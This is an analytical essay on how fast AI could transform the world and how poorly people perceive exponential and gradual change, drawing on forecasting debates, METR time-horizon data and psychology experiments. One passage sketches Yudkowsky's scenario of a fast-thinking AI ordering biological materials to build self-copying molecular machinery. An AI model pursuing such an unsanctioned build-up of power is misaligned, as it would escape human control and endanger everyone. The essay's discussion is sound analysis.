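William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make the argument with only a tenfold speed-up. They ask what would have happened if all the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had occurred between 1925 and 1935.

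The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires break up, 30 newly independent states form within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in less than eight months.

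The Cuban missile crisis, which actually lasted 13 days, is over in 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. On average, the world goes through more than one nuclear close call a year.

If people had also thought and acted ten times faster, events would have unfolded in the same way, only on different dates. Kennedy would have reached the same decision in a tenth of the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This leaves people a tenth of the normal waking time to understand each development and respond to it.

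To support the claim that this would harm decisions, they quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban negotiations. He wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's opinion about a hypothetical, though he had watched his colleagues' views develop over those days.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is more likely than not to produce a century of progress in ten years. Their model, which allows for easy discoveries running out and for diminishing returns when more researchers work at once, requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or roughly one doubling a year. They expect AI research effort to grow about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, even if the computing power used to train AI stops growing. They raise the requirement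 to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which is still far below the growth they expect. But they assume the size of that allowance rather than measuring it. If some experiments take a fixed time, more thinking will not shorten them, and raising the required growth in research effort does not account for this.

### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Suppose a project needs a weeks of thinking and b weeks of physical work or waiting, one after the other. If thinking becomes s times faster, the project takes

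a/s + b weeks.

A project with nine weeks of thinking and one week of testing takes ten weeks. Making the thinking ten times faster cuts this to 1.9 weeks, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to 1.09. Making it a million times faster saves only about 15 more hours, because the week of testing remains. Kelly's term for overlooking this limit is "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve physical problems quickly.

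Yudkowsky's own scenario includes a delay for physical work. His machine works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made biological materials and waits for a courier. He guesses that it would need about a week to gain what he calls rapid infrastructure, such as molecular machines that can build copies of themselves. Events would run at the machine's speed only after that. Programs such as AlphaFold have since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and no self-copying molecular machinery has followed. This does not refute the scenario, because AlphaFold was not carrying out a plan to build such machinery, but it shows how much work can remain after a machine has solved one of the intellectual problems.

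AI research itself involves waiting. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses the sixty-fold example, in which a minute for a person is like an hour for the machine. Yet it reports that few people now think an overnight takeoff is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. It cites Davidson's estimate that automated research would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten, which is a much smaller speed-up than the hardware's.

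Outside the laboratory, learning from use adds a further delay. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, published in April 2025, Cotra debated this with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, where data arrive slowly and people may not want to be test subjects while a system makes mistakes. The consequences of errors matter too. He found tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a shopping agent takes real actions and its mistakes can be expensive. He expected AI to affect the wider world gradually, over decades, whatever happened inside AI companies.

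Cotra asked whether systems could learn most of what they need from games, computer code and simulations, and transfer those skills to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his speed limit. He said he would be persuaded by a system that learned a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in a laboratory. A general assistant that could send emails and book flights reliably enough for him to use would also make him reconsider. His limit is therefore an empirical claim about how AI learns, and better training methods could weaken it.

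Forethought has several replies to the physical objection. Researchers could analyse old data again and replace some experiments with simulations. When experiments are scarce, it is worth putting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing and designing each one. People could build more equipment and later automate it with robots. Because overall progress is an average across fields, rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could outweigh slow ones in particle physics or drug testing.

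The last of these replies supports the forecast of a century of progress in a decade more than it supports the argument about human decisions, which depends on the speed of progress in the fields that produce consequences. A hundred years of progress in pure mathematics could raise the average a great deal without giving any government an urgent choice. The atomic bomb forced decisions because people built it, and a weapon that exists only as a design would force fewer.

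Robots could eventually ease the limit on construction. 80,000 Hours expects the gains from AI without physical bodies to fade if there are no robots, and suggests that converted car factories might produce between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Nobody knows how quickly robots could build the solar panels, chip factories and robots needed to make the next generation. 80,000 Hours notes that fruit flies can reproduce in about a week, so fast copying is physically possible, but this gives little indication of when engineers could match it.

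Cotra's main reply is that she fears companies will use AI almost entirely to speed up AI research and do little to make it useful to customers until the end. Outsiders would then see the late, sudden change of her fast-takeoff scenario. She also distinguishes the time until AI has replaced every job from the time until its first explosive consequence. Cautious hospitals and law firms can delay the replacement of jobs for decades, but they can't delay someone using AI for an attack, who won't wait for a regulator's approval.

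Narayanan doubted that companies could keep product development to a minimum, because he thinks much of the learning has to come from deployment. But even if he is right about ordinary adoption, Cotra's distinction means that a few events could still happen very quickly while the average moves slowly.

### Faster advice and earlier decisions

People might use AI to speed up their own decisions. If a one-week decision consists of five days of analysis and two days of discussion and voting, AI that did the analysis in an hour would cut the total to just over two days. As with research, the steps that AI does not shorten limit the overall speedup. Forethought expects AI advisers to help significantly but thinks human brains and institutional timetables will still slow decisions down. It adds that people may struggle to judge between conflicting advice from different systems, or become more stubborn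 because they know how persuasive AI can be.

Leaders could avoid the remaining delay by letting AI decide. Narayanan described the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers. The defences had to act in seconds instead of days or weeks, so a human could not approve each step. He thinks defenders need this speed to have the advantage.

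Cotra described the same pressure in business. If every rival follows its AI's strategy, human chief executives may have to do the same and remain in charge in name only. Narayanan agreed that the world is gradually moving in this direction but was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies' current dependence on the internet. Delegation lets an organisation keep pace with events, but its human leaders would learn the results afterwards, just like the people in the argument who cannot keep up.

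People keep more control if they decide in advance. A government can debate an issue now and agree what it will do if a specified trigger occurs, so that later it only has to recognise the trigger in time. Forethought recommends that governments begin designing laws on claims to resources in space and on the rights of digital beings before either becomes urgent. It also recommends explaining possible challenges to leaders early, so that they need less time to catch up when they have to choose.

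This works only for events someone has foreseen. Narayanan compared the present to the 1760s, when people might usefully have thought about industrialisation but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

Cotra described a case in which waiting for evidence would leave governments unable to act on it. A trial in 2027 might show that AI can guide untrained people through making a dangerous pathogen. If developers have already published models with that ability for anyone to download, no government can recall them, and officials may wish they had restricted such releases in 2025. Narayanan replied that restricting such models now would require much more evidence, and that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took what many people see as heavy-handed measures against speculative risks. He had already accepted that a pause in AI development could be justified if a trial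 gave strong evidence of the danger and a pause would keep the ability from attackers. Both favoured better testing, which would give an earlier warning.

### The version that survives

The claim that people will see only finished results depends on machines that think very fast and also control equipment that can act nearly as fast. For this equipment, Yudkowsky proposes molecular machinery, which nobody has built. Until something like it exists, a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would spend most of its subjective time waiting for its equipment to act.

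A more modest version of the argument needs much smaller numbers. If a law on AI took two years to pass, the field would meanwhile make six years of progress at the old pace on Davidson's central estimate, or twenty on his upper figure. 80,000 Hours notes that less than three years of progress separated OpenAI's GPT-4 from GPT-5, so even on the central estimate, legislators who began with GPT-4 in mind would finish at least two such gaps later. They would still see the change happening, but each draft would describe systems that companies had already replaced.

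This version of the argument depends on how much events and decisions can each be sped up. Software can spread in minutes, while a parliament needs time to reach agreement however good its advice is, so events can outpace its decisions. A power station takes years to build, so officials who have fast advice may decide about it well before it opens. During the same takeoff, people could therefore be unable to keep up with events in computer security but still have ample time to plan for energy.

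Cotra and Narayanan also identified evidence that could show whether change was happening faster inside AI companies than elsewhere. Cotra proposed tracking how much the companies' staff gain from AI, and whether they let it lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. Narayanan said rapid growth in such delegation would substantially change his views.

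## Experiments and forecasting records on judging exponential growth

Outsiders can use signs of acceleration inside AI companies only if they can judge where a trend is heading. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this ability by showing people a quantity that grows exponentially and asking how large it will become. Most people answer far too low, an error researchers call exponential growth bias. Participants usually have the correct growth figures in front of them and still misjudge the pace, expecting much less growth than the figures imply.

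### Guessing the next numbers in a series

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. Participants saw a value for each of five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated by intuition what the value would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. According to the legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90 percent of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it, which in this example would be about 2,200. Someone who added the last increase, 93, for each further year would get 613.

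Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well. Where the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people behave as if it multiplied by

α × e^(βb),

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the multiplier falls from 2.7 to 1.2, and five more years take 148 to about 400 instead of 22,000. People seem to grasp that the quantity is multiplying, but they use far too small a multiplier. Estimating year by year instead of in one leap did not help them, because they repeated the same small multiplier at every step.

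Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, that students underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more numbers. They gave 128 psychology students at Leiden series that covered the same range with three, five or seven numbers. For example, a series from 3 to 148 could appear as 3, 20, 148 or as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Where the true curve reaches about 8,100, the formulas fitted to the students' answers give about 780 for those who saw three numbers, 440 for five and 320 for seven.

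The researchers' explanation is that people judge growth from the first few differences in a series, which get smaller as the numbers get closer together. This would also explain why people do better when a series falls, since the largest differences then come first. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that errors were much smaller for falling series and that about a quarter of participants who worked with numbers met the mathematical standard. If the same holds for AI, a company that issues many small upgrades may lead its customers to expect less future progress than one that issues a few large ones. But the Leiden students had only 20 seconds for each problem and no reason to care about the answer.

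Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. The evidence for the bias doesn't depend on that study, because later experiments with other people and tasks have found errors in the same direction.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) cites a 2009 study by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman as evidence that the bias also affects households' financial decisions. A debt of $1,000 at 20 percent interest grows to about $6,200 in ten years if the borrower repays nothing, but a borrower who assumes linear growth would expect $3,000. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that participants in an experiment with financial incentives strongly overestimated the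 accuracy of their answers.

### Pandemic experiments and what reduced the error

In March 2020, recorded coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days, and the pandemic dominated the news. Lammers and colleagues ran three online studies that month, each with more than 500 American adults according to a summary on the website TherapyToronto.

In one study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7 percent. This matters for judging any fast transition while it is under way, because people who remember the starting level as higher than it was will think less has changed since. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which suggests that political loyalties also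 influence how fast people think something is growing.

In another study, some participants first read that US cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine the growth as linear. Their guesses were closer to the true curve but still too low. In the remaining study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. Those who first estimated four intermediate values, three days apart, gave final figures 173 percent higher than those who made a single estimate.

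In both studies, the participants who received help were also more supportive of social distancing (P = 0.019 and P = 0.024). This is evidence that correcting the error changed opinions, but the paper gives no effect sizes.

Intermediate steps had made no difference in the 1970s, probably because the earlier participants had to work out the multiplier for themselves and then repeated the wrong one. The Americans knew that the number doubled at every step, so they only had to keep doubling.

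The way growth is described also affects how people judge it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students in Switzerland a scenario with 974 initial cases. Some read that cases grew by 26 percent a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. Some then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

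| Description of growth | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days to 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

When people were asked for a number of cases, using doubling times cut the share who underestimated growth by 24 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 13 to 34). Asking for a date instead of a quantity helped more. People can work out a date by counting doublings, such as ten doublings of three days each, even if they can't picture a million cases.

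The error also depends on how many doublings the question covers. Schonger and Sele also asked about a slower outbreak, in which cases doubled every eight days and reached about 13,000 in 30 days, after fewer than four doublings. Students who were given the doubling time had a median answer of 15,000, slightly too high. A person's forecast of a trend may therefore be reasonable for the next few months but far too low for the next few years.

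People found it especially hard to judge the benefit of preventive measures that slow growth. Slowing the outbreak from a three-day to an eight-day doubling time would avoid about 985,000 cases in 30 days. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who read growth rates and 82,000 among those who read doubling times. When asked instead how much time the measures would gain before the millionth case, students who read doubling times gave a median answer of 50 days, which is correct. This suggests that officials who want the public to understand the value of slowing something down should talk about the time gained.

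Knowing about the bias did not protect people from it. More than four-fifths of the students who estimated case numbers expected other participants to guess too low, yet most of them guessed too low themselves. According to Schonger and Sele, teaching partly corrected the error in some studies and had almost no effect in others. Lammers and colleagues think their own short instructions may have worked because the topic was personally relevant. They point to earlier research in Israel, where living through the hyperinflation of the early 1980s seemed to make people more receptive to correction. People who had lived through several doublings of AI might therefore learn faster than students given abstract numbers.

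Charts with a logarithmic scale can also reduce the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 paper based on 122 participants, found that people underestimated growth even though the pandemic had made them highly aware of it. Their estimates were worst when the chart had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced, and more accurate when the scale was logarithmic.

### The same error applied to AI

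Suppose again that the longest task an AI system can complete grows from one hour to two hours in four months. If the length keeps doubling at that rate, it reaches 64 hours at month 24, after six doublings. A forecaster who instead adds an hour every four months would expect 7 hours at month 24, and would not expect 64 hours until month 252, 21 years after the start.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people tend to expect linear change, so policymakers risk underestimating how rapid and disruptive AI will be. They suggest that society may be making this mistake, but do not test it.

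A test would have to separate a forecaster's assumptions from their arithmetic. In the example, someone who expects a doubling every four months but predicts 20 hours at month 24 is showing exponential growth bias, because their own assumption implies 64 hours. Someone who predicts 20 hours because they expect the doublings to slow down may be wrong about the slowdown, but their arithmetic could be correct. Professional forecasters also have advantages that the students lacked. They can use a calculator, and they often discuss AI in terms of a doubling time and a date for reaching some threshold, which is the form that produced the fewest errors in Switzerland.

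### METR's time horizon

Much of the discussion of doubling times for AI uses a measure from METR called the time horizon. It states how long a task an AI model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent, where the length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. In the version that Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describe, METR tested 28 models on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. For each model, it fitted the curve

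p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon is thus not the time the model itself spends working, and an employer who needs reliable results could only give such a model much shorter tasks.

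METR then plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. In 2025 it reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 170 hours, so growing from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes a little over seven doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

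METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on which models it includes. In a January 2026 update, METR estimated about 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter, but a new method that sped up progress once could produce the same figures. METR later corrected its own method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

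METR also considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, very different horizons fit its results almost equally well. Until METR adds longer tasks, its chart cannot show whether progress beyond 16 hours is speeding up or slowing down.

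### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The seven-month trend can be treated as a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, the best model a year later would have reached a little over three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. Someone who extended the published exponential correctly would therefore have underestimated the horizon by a factor of nearly four. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that people can underestimate AI progress without exponential growth bias, in this case because the trend had changed.

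Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have also moved earlier over the longer term. The forecasting website Metaculus asks its users when developers will launch the first general AI system. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median answer was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. The expected wait shrank from 42 years to six, although only about six years had passed.

This revision is consistent with early forecasters having underestimated the pace, but it does not show that they did, because the outcome is not yet known. The people answering the question may have changed, and the crowd may now overestimate the pace. Even if 2032 proves right, the forecasters of 2020 may have extrapolated correctly from what they knew and then learned something new when better models appeared. Their forecasts would be evidence of the bias only if their own assumptions implied faster progress than they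 predicted.

### An S-curve through the same data

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, stops accelerating at an inflection point and then levels off. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on, as the example of task lengths shows. In the table below, each column begins at one hour and reaches two hours at month 4.

| Month | Doubling every four months | S-curve levelling off at 16 hours | Straight line |
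|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 12 | 8 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 16 | 16 | 9.3 | 5 |
| 20 | 32 | 12.0 | 6 |
| 24 | 64 | 13.9 | 7 |

The exponential and the S-curve differ by only 6 percent at month 8, but by month 24 the exponential is more than four times as high.

METR had also considered an S-curve but estimated that its inflection point lay far in the future. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 leading models METR had measured, the newest from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that progress had already stopped accelerating. Their curve also fit the measured horizons much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

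The two fits weight errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally whether a model's horizon is ten seconds or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the newest models largely determine their fit and the early ones, with their very short horizons, hardly affect it. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and they measured its errors on the same 15 data points they used to fit it. They acknowledge that the comparison is not direct and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. Their stated aim is to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

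Later measurements count strongly against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, so the curve should level off at about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 has a measured horizon of 12 hours, well above that limit.

The paper's more detailed model, which is harder to dismiss, treats a system's ability as the product of two parts, the underlying language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning, and gives each part its own S-curve. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for the underlying model and June 2026 for reasoning. When one part levels off, rapid improvement in the other can keep the total rising steeply. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at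 first, then at a falling percentage rate, and finally levels off after the last part passes its inflection point. On this view, exponential growth can continue only if researchers keep finding new methods to add to the product.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such discoveries will continue, and fitting a curve to past data cannot settle that. A slowdown after June 2026 would support the two-part model, but by then leading models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, so the evidence would have to come from longer tasks or other measures, such as Epoch's capabilities index.

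The main difference between judging AI and taking part in one of the experiments is that the psychologists chose the curve, so they knew when an answer was too low. A student who expected the task length in the table to reach 14 hours at month 24 would have failed a test about doubling, but the same answer about a real AI system could be correct. The experiments give forecasters good reason to check the arithmetic behind a low estimate, but they don't show whether AI progress is exponential.

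## Experiments and field data on noticing gradual change

Researchers told participants in the experiments on exponential growth that a quantity was rising. In ordinary life, people first have to detect a change among the usual ups and downs, then interpret it by judging whether it is real and will last, and finally decide whether to act. A textbook from Central New Mexico Community College separates the first two steps in the case of emergencies, noting that people can notice an emergency without interpreting it as one.

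An insurance clerk who sees an AI system settle a difficult claim may dismiss it as a fluke, or he may believe what he saw but do nothing because his colleagues seem unconcerned. Better measurement would help a clerk who had missed the change, but not one who was waiting for his colleagues to react.

### How much evidence people want

In 2017 the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein published ten studies of when people decide that a change is lasting. Jacobs describes two of them in *Negativity Can Be Pretty Human, Turns Out*. In the first, 239 participants read eight scenarios of gradual change. In one, participants said how many poor performances, from one to ten, would convince them that a good athlete was in lasting decline, or how many good ones would convince them that a poor athlete was improving. Whatever the topic, participants needed less evidence to conclude that something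 was declining than that it was improving.

In the other study, 500 people saw a deliberately ambiguous graph that supposedly showed the US economy from the 1950s to the 2000s. The researchers told half of them that it showed gradual improvement and the other half that it showed gradual decline. Those told it showed decline were more likely to see a clear trend rather than noise. Both groups saw the same graph, so they differed in how they interpreted it rather than in what they could detect.

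One development in AI can be an improvement for one person and a decline for another. A translator and her client, for example, may read the same ten good machine translations. O'Brien and Klein's studies did not test this situation, but if their result carries over, the translator, who stands to lose work, will need fewer examples than her client to conclude that her trade has changed.

O'Brien and Klein had already found the same asymmetry in judgements of moral character, according to Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point*, so their two papers do not independently confirm each other. A looser comparison comes from medical research on how far a symptom score must move before a patient feels better or worse. *Linking the Tinnitus Questionnaire and the subjective Clinical Global Impression* cites studies in which patients with tinnitus or chronic pain felt small deteriorations sooner than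 small improvements, and others in which cancer patients felt small improvements sooner. In *The Autism Impact Measure (AIM)*, carers of autistic children needed only half as large a change to report improvement as to report deterioration, perhaps because parents are reluctant to report that a child is getting worse. These medical studies are a reason to doubt that people always see decline first, although they do not replicate O'Brien and Klein's work.

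People's judgments of change also depend on what they already know. In an experiment in *The Improvement Default*, participants rated recent change in a place called Avalon on a scale where 4 was the midpoint between decline and improvement. With no information, their average rating was 4.93, so they assumed Avalon was getting better. With a mixture of good and bad news, the average was 3.57, slightly toward decline.

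People also overestimate how much information they need to reach a judgment. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) describes seven studies with more than 2,000 participants. Some people received information piece by piece and stopped once they had made up their minds. Others saw a sample and predicted how many pieces they would need, and their predictions were too high. O'Brien and Klein's athletics question asked for a similar prediction, so the numbers people gave were probably also too high, although this alone would not explain the gap between decline and improvement. Someone who says she would need to see ten flawless demonstrations to believe that AI can do her job may be convinced by four.

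### Progress that falls short of a category

A change seems larger when it crosses a boundary. In experiments with a total of 2,880 participants, *Perceiving Attitude Change* found that a shift in someone's opinion from negative to positive seemed larger than an equal shift from very negative to slightly negative.

In *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress*, O'Brien (2022) ran 14 experiments with 10,556 adults to study how people judge progress that falls short of a threshold. In the first, 401 people compared pairs such as two manufacturers trying to reduce their environmental damage. One in each pair had a higher improvement score, by 20 points on average, and participants could choose the better one or call the two no different. Some also learned of a pass mark, which both had missed or both had cleared. In the second experiment, O'Brien kept the scores the same and moved the pass mark. In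 the third, he replaced the scores with lists of three reforms and told some participants that one reform was the most important.

| Comparison | Better one chosen, no pass mark or key reform | Better one chosen, both fell short | Better one chosen, both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low scores | 85% | 55% | – |
| Two high scores | 82% | – | 76% |
| Same scores, different pass marks | 78% | 60% | 75% |
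| Lists of reforms | 85% | 69% | 84% |

People therefore dismissed differences between failures much more than differences between successes. In another experiment, with 304 people, participants saw less difference in effort between two organisations when both had failed, and gave the more improved one less extra credit. O'Brien argues that falling short looks like a lack of serious intent. He assumes that most participants could tell the two apart but chose not to reward the difference, which would mean they misinterpreted it rather than failed to notice it.

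In the final experiment, 628 participants divided a reward fund between countries ranked on a real index of climate performance. When the two countries were among the best performers, the higher-ranked one received 6.3 percentage points more of the fund. When they were among the worst, with a similar gap in rank and score, it received only 2.9 points more. O'Brien had predicted that hiding the index's category labels would weaken this effect, but it did not do so significantly. He suspects that people saw the top and bottom of a long list as separate categories anyway.

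"Human-level AI" can work like one of O'Brien's pass marks. Someone who asks only whether a system has reached it may treat a system that can handle a one-hour task the same as one that can handle a twelve-hour task, since both fall short. If this effect depends on judgements of effort, it should be weaker for machines than for companies that promised a breakthrough and missed their date, because people don't suspect a program of not trying. More than half of O'Brien's participants still picked the better of two failures.

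The boundary can also move. In experiments by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people picking out blue dots began to call purplish ones blue once blue dots became rare. Harvard Gazette's *We solved the problem! Now let’s unsolve it* (2018) explains that people similarly widen their idea of a problem as it becomes less common, and so discount progress against it. Users of an AI system that makes fewer serious errors each year may start counting clumsy phrasing as an error, and then report that the system fails as often as ever.

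### How quickly people's sense of normal shifts

To say that something has changed, people need to remember what it was like before. In *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that his own profession had lost this memory. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured decline from there. Stocks were already smaller when the next generation started, so no one registered the whole loss. The paper is a short essay that doesn't test the idea. The mechanism also depends on one generation of scientists replacing another, which would not happen in a transition lasting three years.

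Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found a faster version of this effect within people's own lives. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, dated March 2014 to November 2016, and selected those with weather words. They tested this method by checking 6,000 posts by hand. For each county and week of the year, their reference was the average temperature from 1981 to 1990. They estimated how the number of weather posts in a week varied with that week's departure from the reference and with the departures in the same week over the previous 15 years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and lasting differences between counties.

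People posted more about the weather when cold weather was colder than the reference or hot, humid weather was hotter. The effect faded as the unusual temperatures recurred. After more than five consecutive years of similar cold, an unusually cold week drew no extra comment. People judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, and the most recent years in that range counted most. Comments on unusual heat faded faster, but this estimate is less precise.

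The number of posts measures what people find worth mentioning, not whether they think the climate is changing. Someone may stop posting about mild winters because all her friends already agree about the cause. Moore and colleagues found that counties where recent temperatures departed from the shifting standard differed in their belief in climate change, but they call this an initial result. They also found that unusual temperatures still made posts more negative in mood after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on them. People had come to expect these temperatures but didn't mind them any less, so silence about a change is weak evidence that people are content with it.

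People who judge change against a moving standard can miss a steady trend for as long as the trend lasts. Suppose a town warms by 0.05°C a year and its people compare each year with the weather four years earlier. The difference they see is 0.2°C after ten years and still 0.2°C after eighty, when the town is 4°C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the standard people use to a high-emissions climate projection for the United States. They found that the average year in this century would be only slightly warmer than people would expect, and 26 percent of years would be cooler.

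The same calculation gives a very different result for AI. If a quantity doubles every T years, people who compare it with its level L years ago always see a ratio of 2^(L/T), so steady exponential growth never looks faster to them. But with a doubling time of four months and a standard of normal that lags by five years, today's level is about 33,000 times what people regard as normal, which nobody would overlook. It would look only twice as high as normal if the standard lagged by four months.

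The weather study doesn't show whether people adjust that fast to technology. Mid-January comes once a year, so people experience it only five times in five years, while someone who uses an AI system at work encounters it several times a day. If adjustment depends on the number of encounters rather than years, heavy users could get used to a new system within weeks. Under hyperbolic growth, people would eventually notice the change even if they adjusted quickly, because the change within any fixed adjustment period keeps getting larger.

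The five-year estimate comes from one country, one platform and less than three years of posts, and it covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues think storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to. By analogy, people might quickly stop remarking on better AI models but keep talking about an AI system that caused an accident.

### Temperatures and frozen lakes

The form of the evidence affects whether people see a change as gradual or abrupt. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends and no sudden shifts.

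People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. *Perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The lake group also thought the town had warmed more, even though the other group had seen the actual temperatures.

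In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 392 people whether the graph they saw contained a point where the pattern clearly changed. Of those who saw the lake data, 73 percent said yes, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures. Participants who reported such a point also rated the effect of climate change higher, but this doesn't establish which judgement came first.

To explain the false jumps, Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that looks for the year i after which the data changed:

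P(change after i | data) ∝ P(change after i) × P(data up to i | θ₁) × P(data after i | θ₂).

For the lake, θ is the chance of freezing, and for temperature it is the average. The model located jumps with more confidence in the lake data than in the temperature data, much as people did. Temperature readings scatter widely around their average, so the model can treat a slow drift as part of the scatter. When the researchers set the assumed scatter far below its actual level, the model located sharper jumps in the temperatures too. But the formula assumes there was one jump and estimates only when it happened, so it explains why people agree on a date more than why they believe in a jump at all.

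The same team found the difference in ratings again among 440 new participants, in a version that added a trend line to the temperature graph, and with real data from five lakes, though they chose the lakes with the strongest trends. Part of the effect may come from the thought of losing skating. When the team relabelled the lake data as winters above or below 29°F, the more emotional wording made a difference only where the trend was unclear. Participants also saw eighty years of data at once instead of living through the change.

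People who judge AI by their own work see something like the lake data, while those who follow an index of test scores see something like the temperatures. Suppose a bookkeeper tries an AI system once a month on her monthly accounts, and its chance of preparing them correctly rises by five percentage points a month, from 10 to 90 percent over 16 months. She will probably see mostly failures at first, then mixed results, then mostly successes, and may remember one month in which it "started working". An analyst with a chart of the success rate would see a straight line. If the bookkeeper reported a jump, she would be sincerely mistaken about the system, though right about when it became useful to her.

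### The smoke-filled room

People may not respond to a change even when they see it clearly. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked people to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. According to Central New Mexico Community College's textbook, after a few minutes the experimenters let white smoke in through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened until it filled the room.

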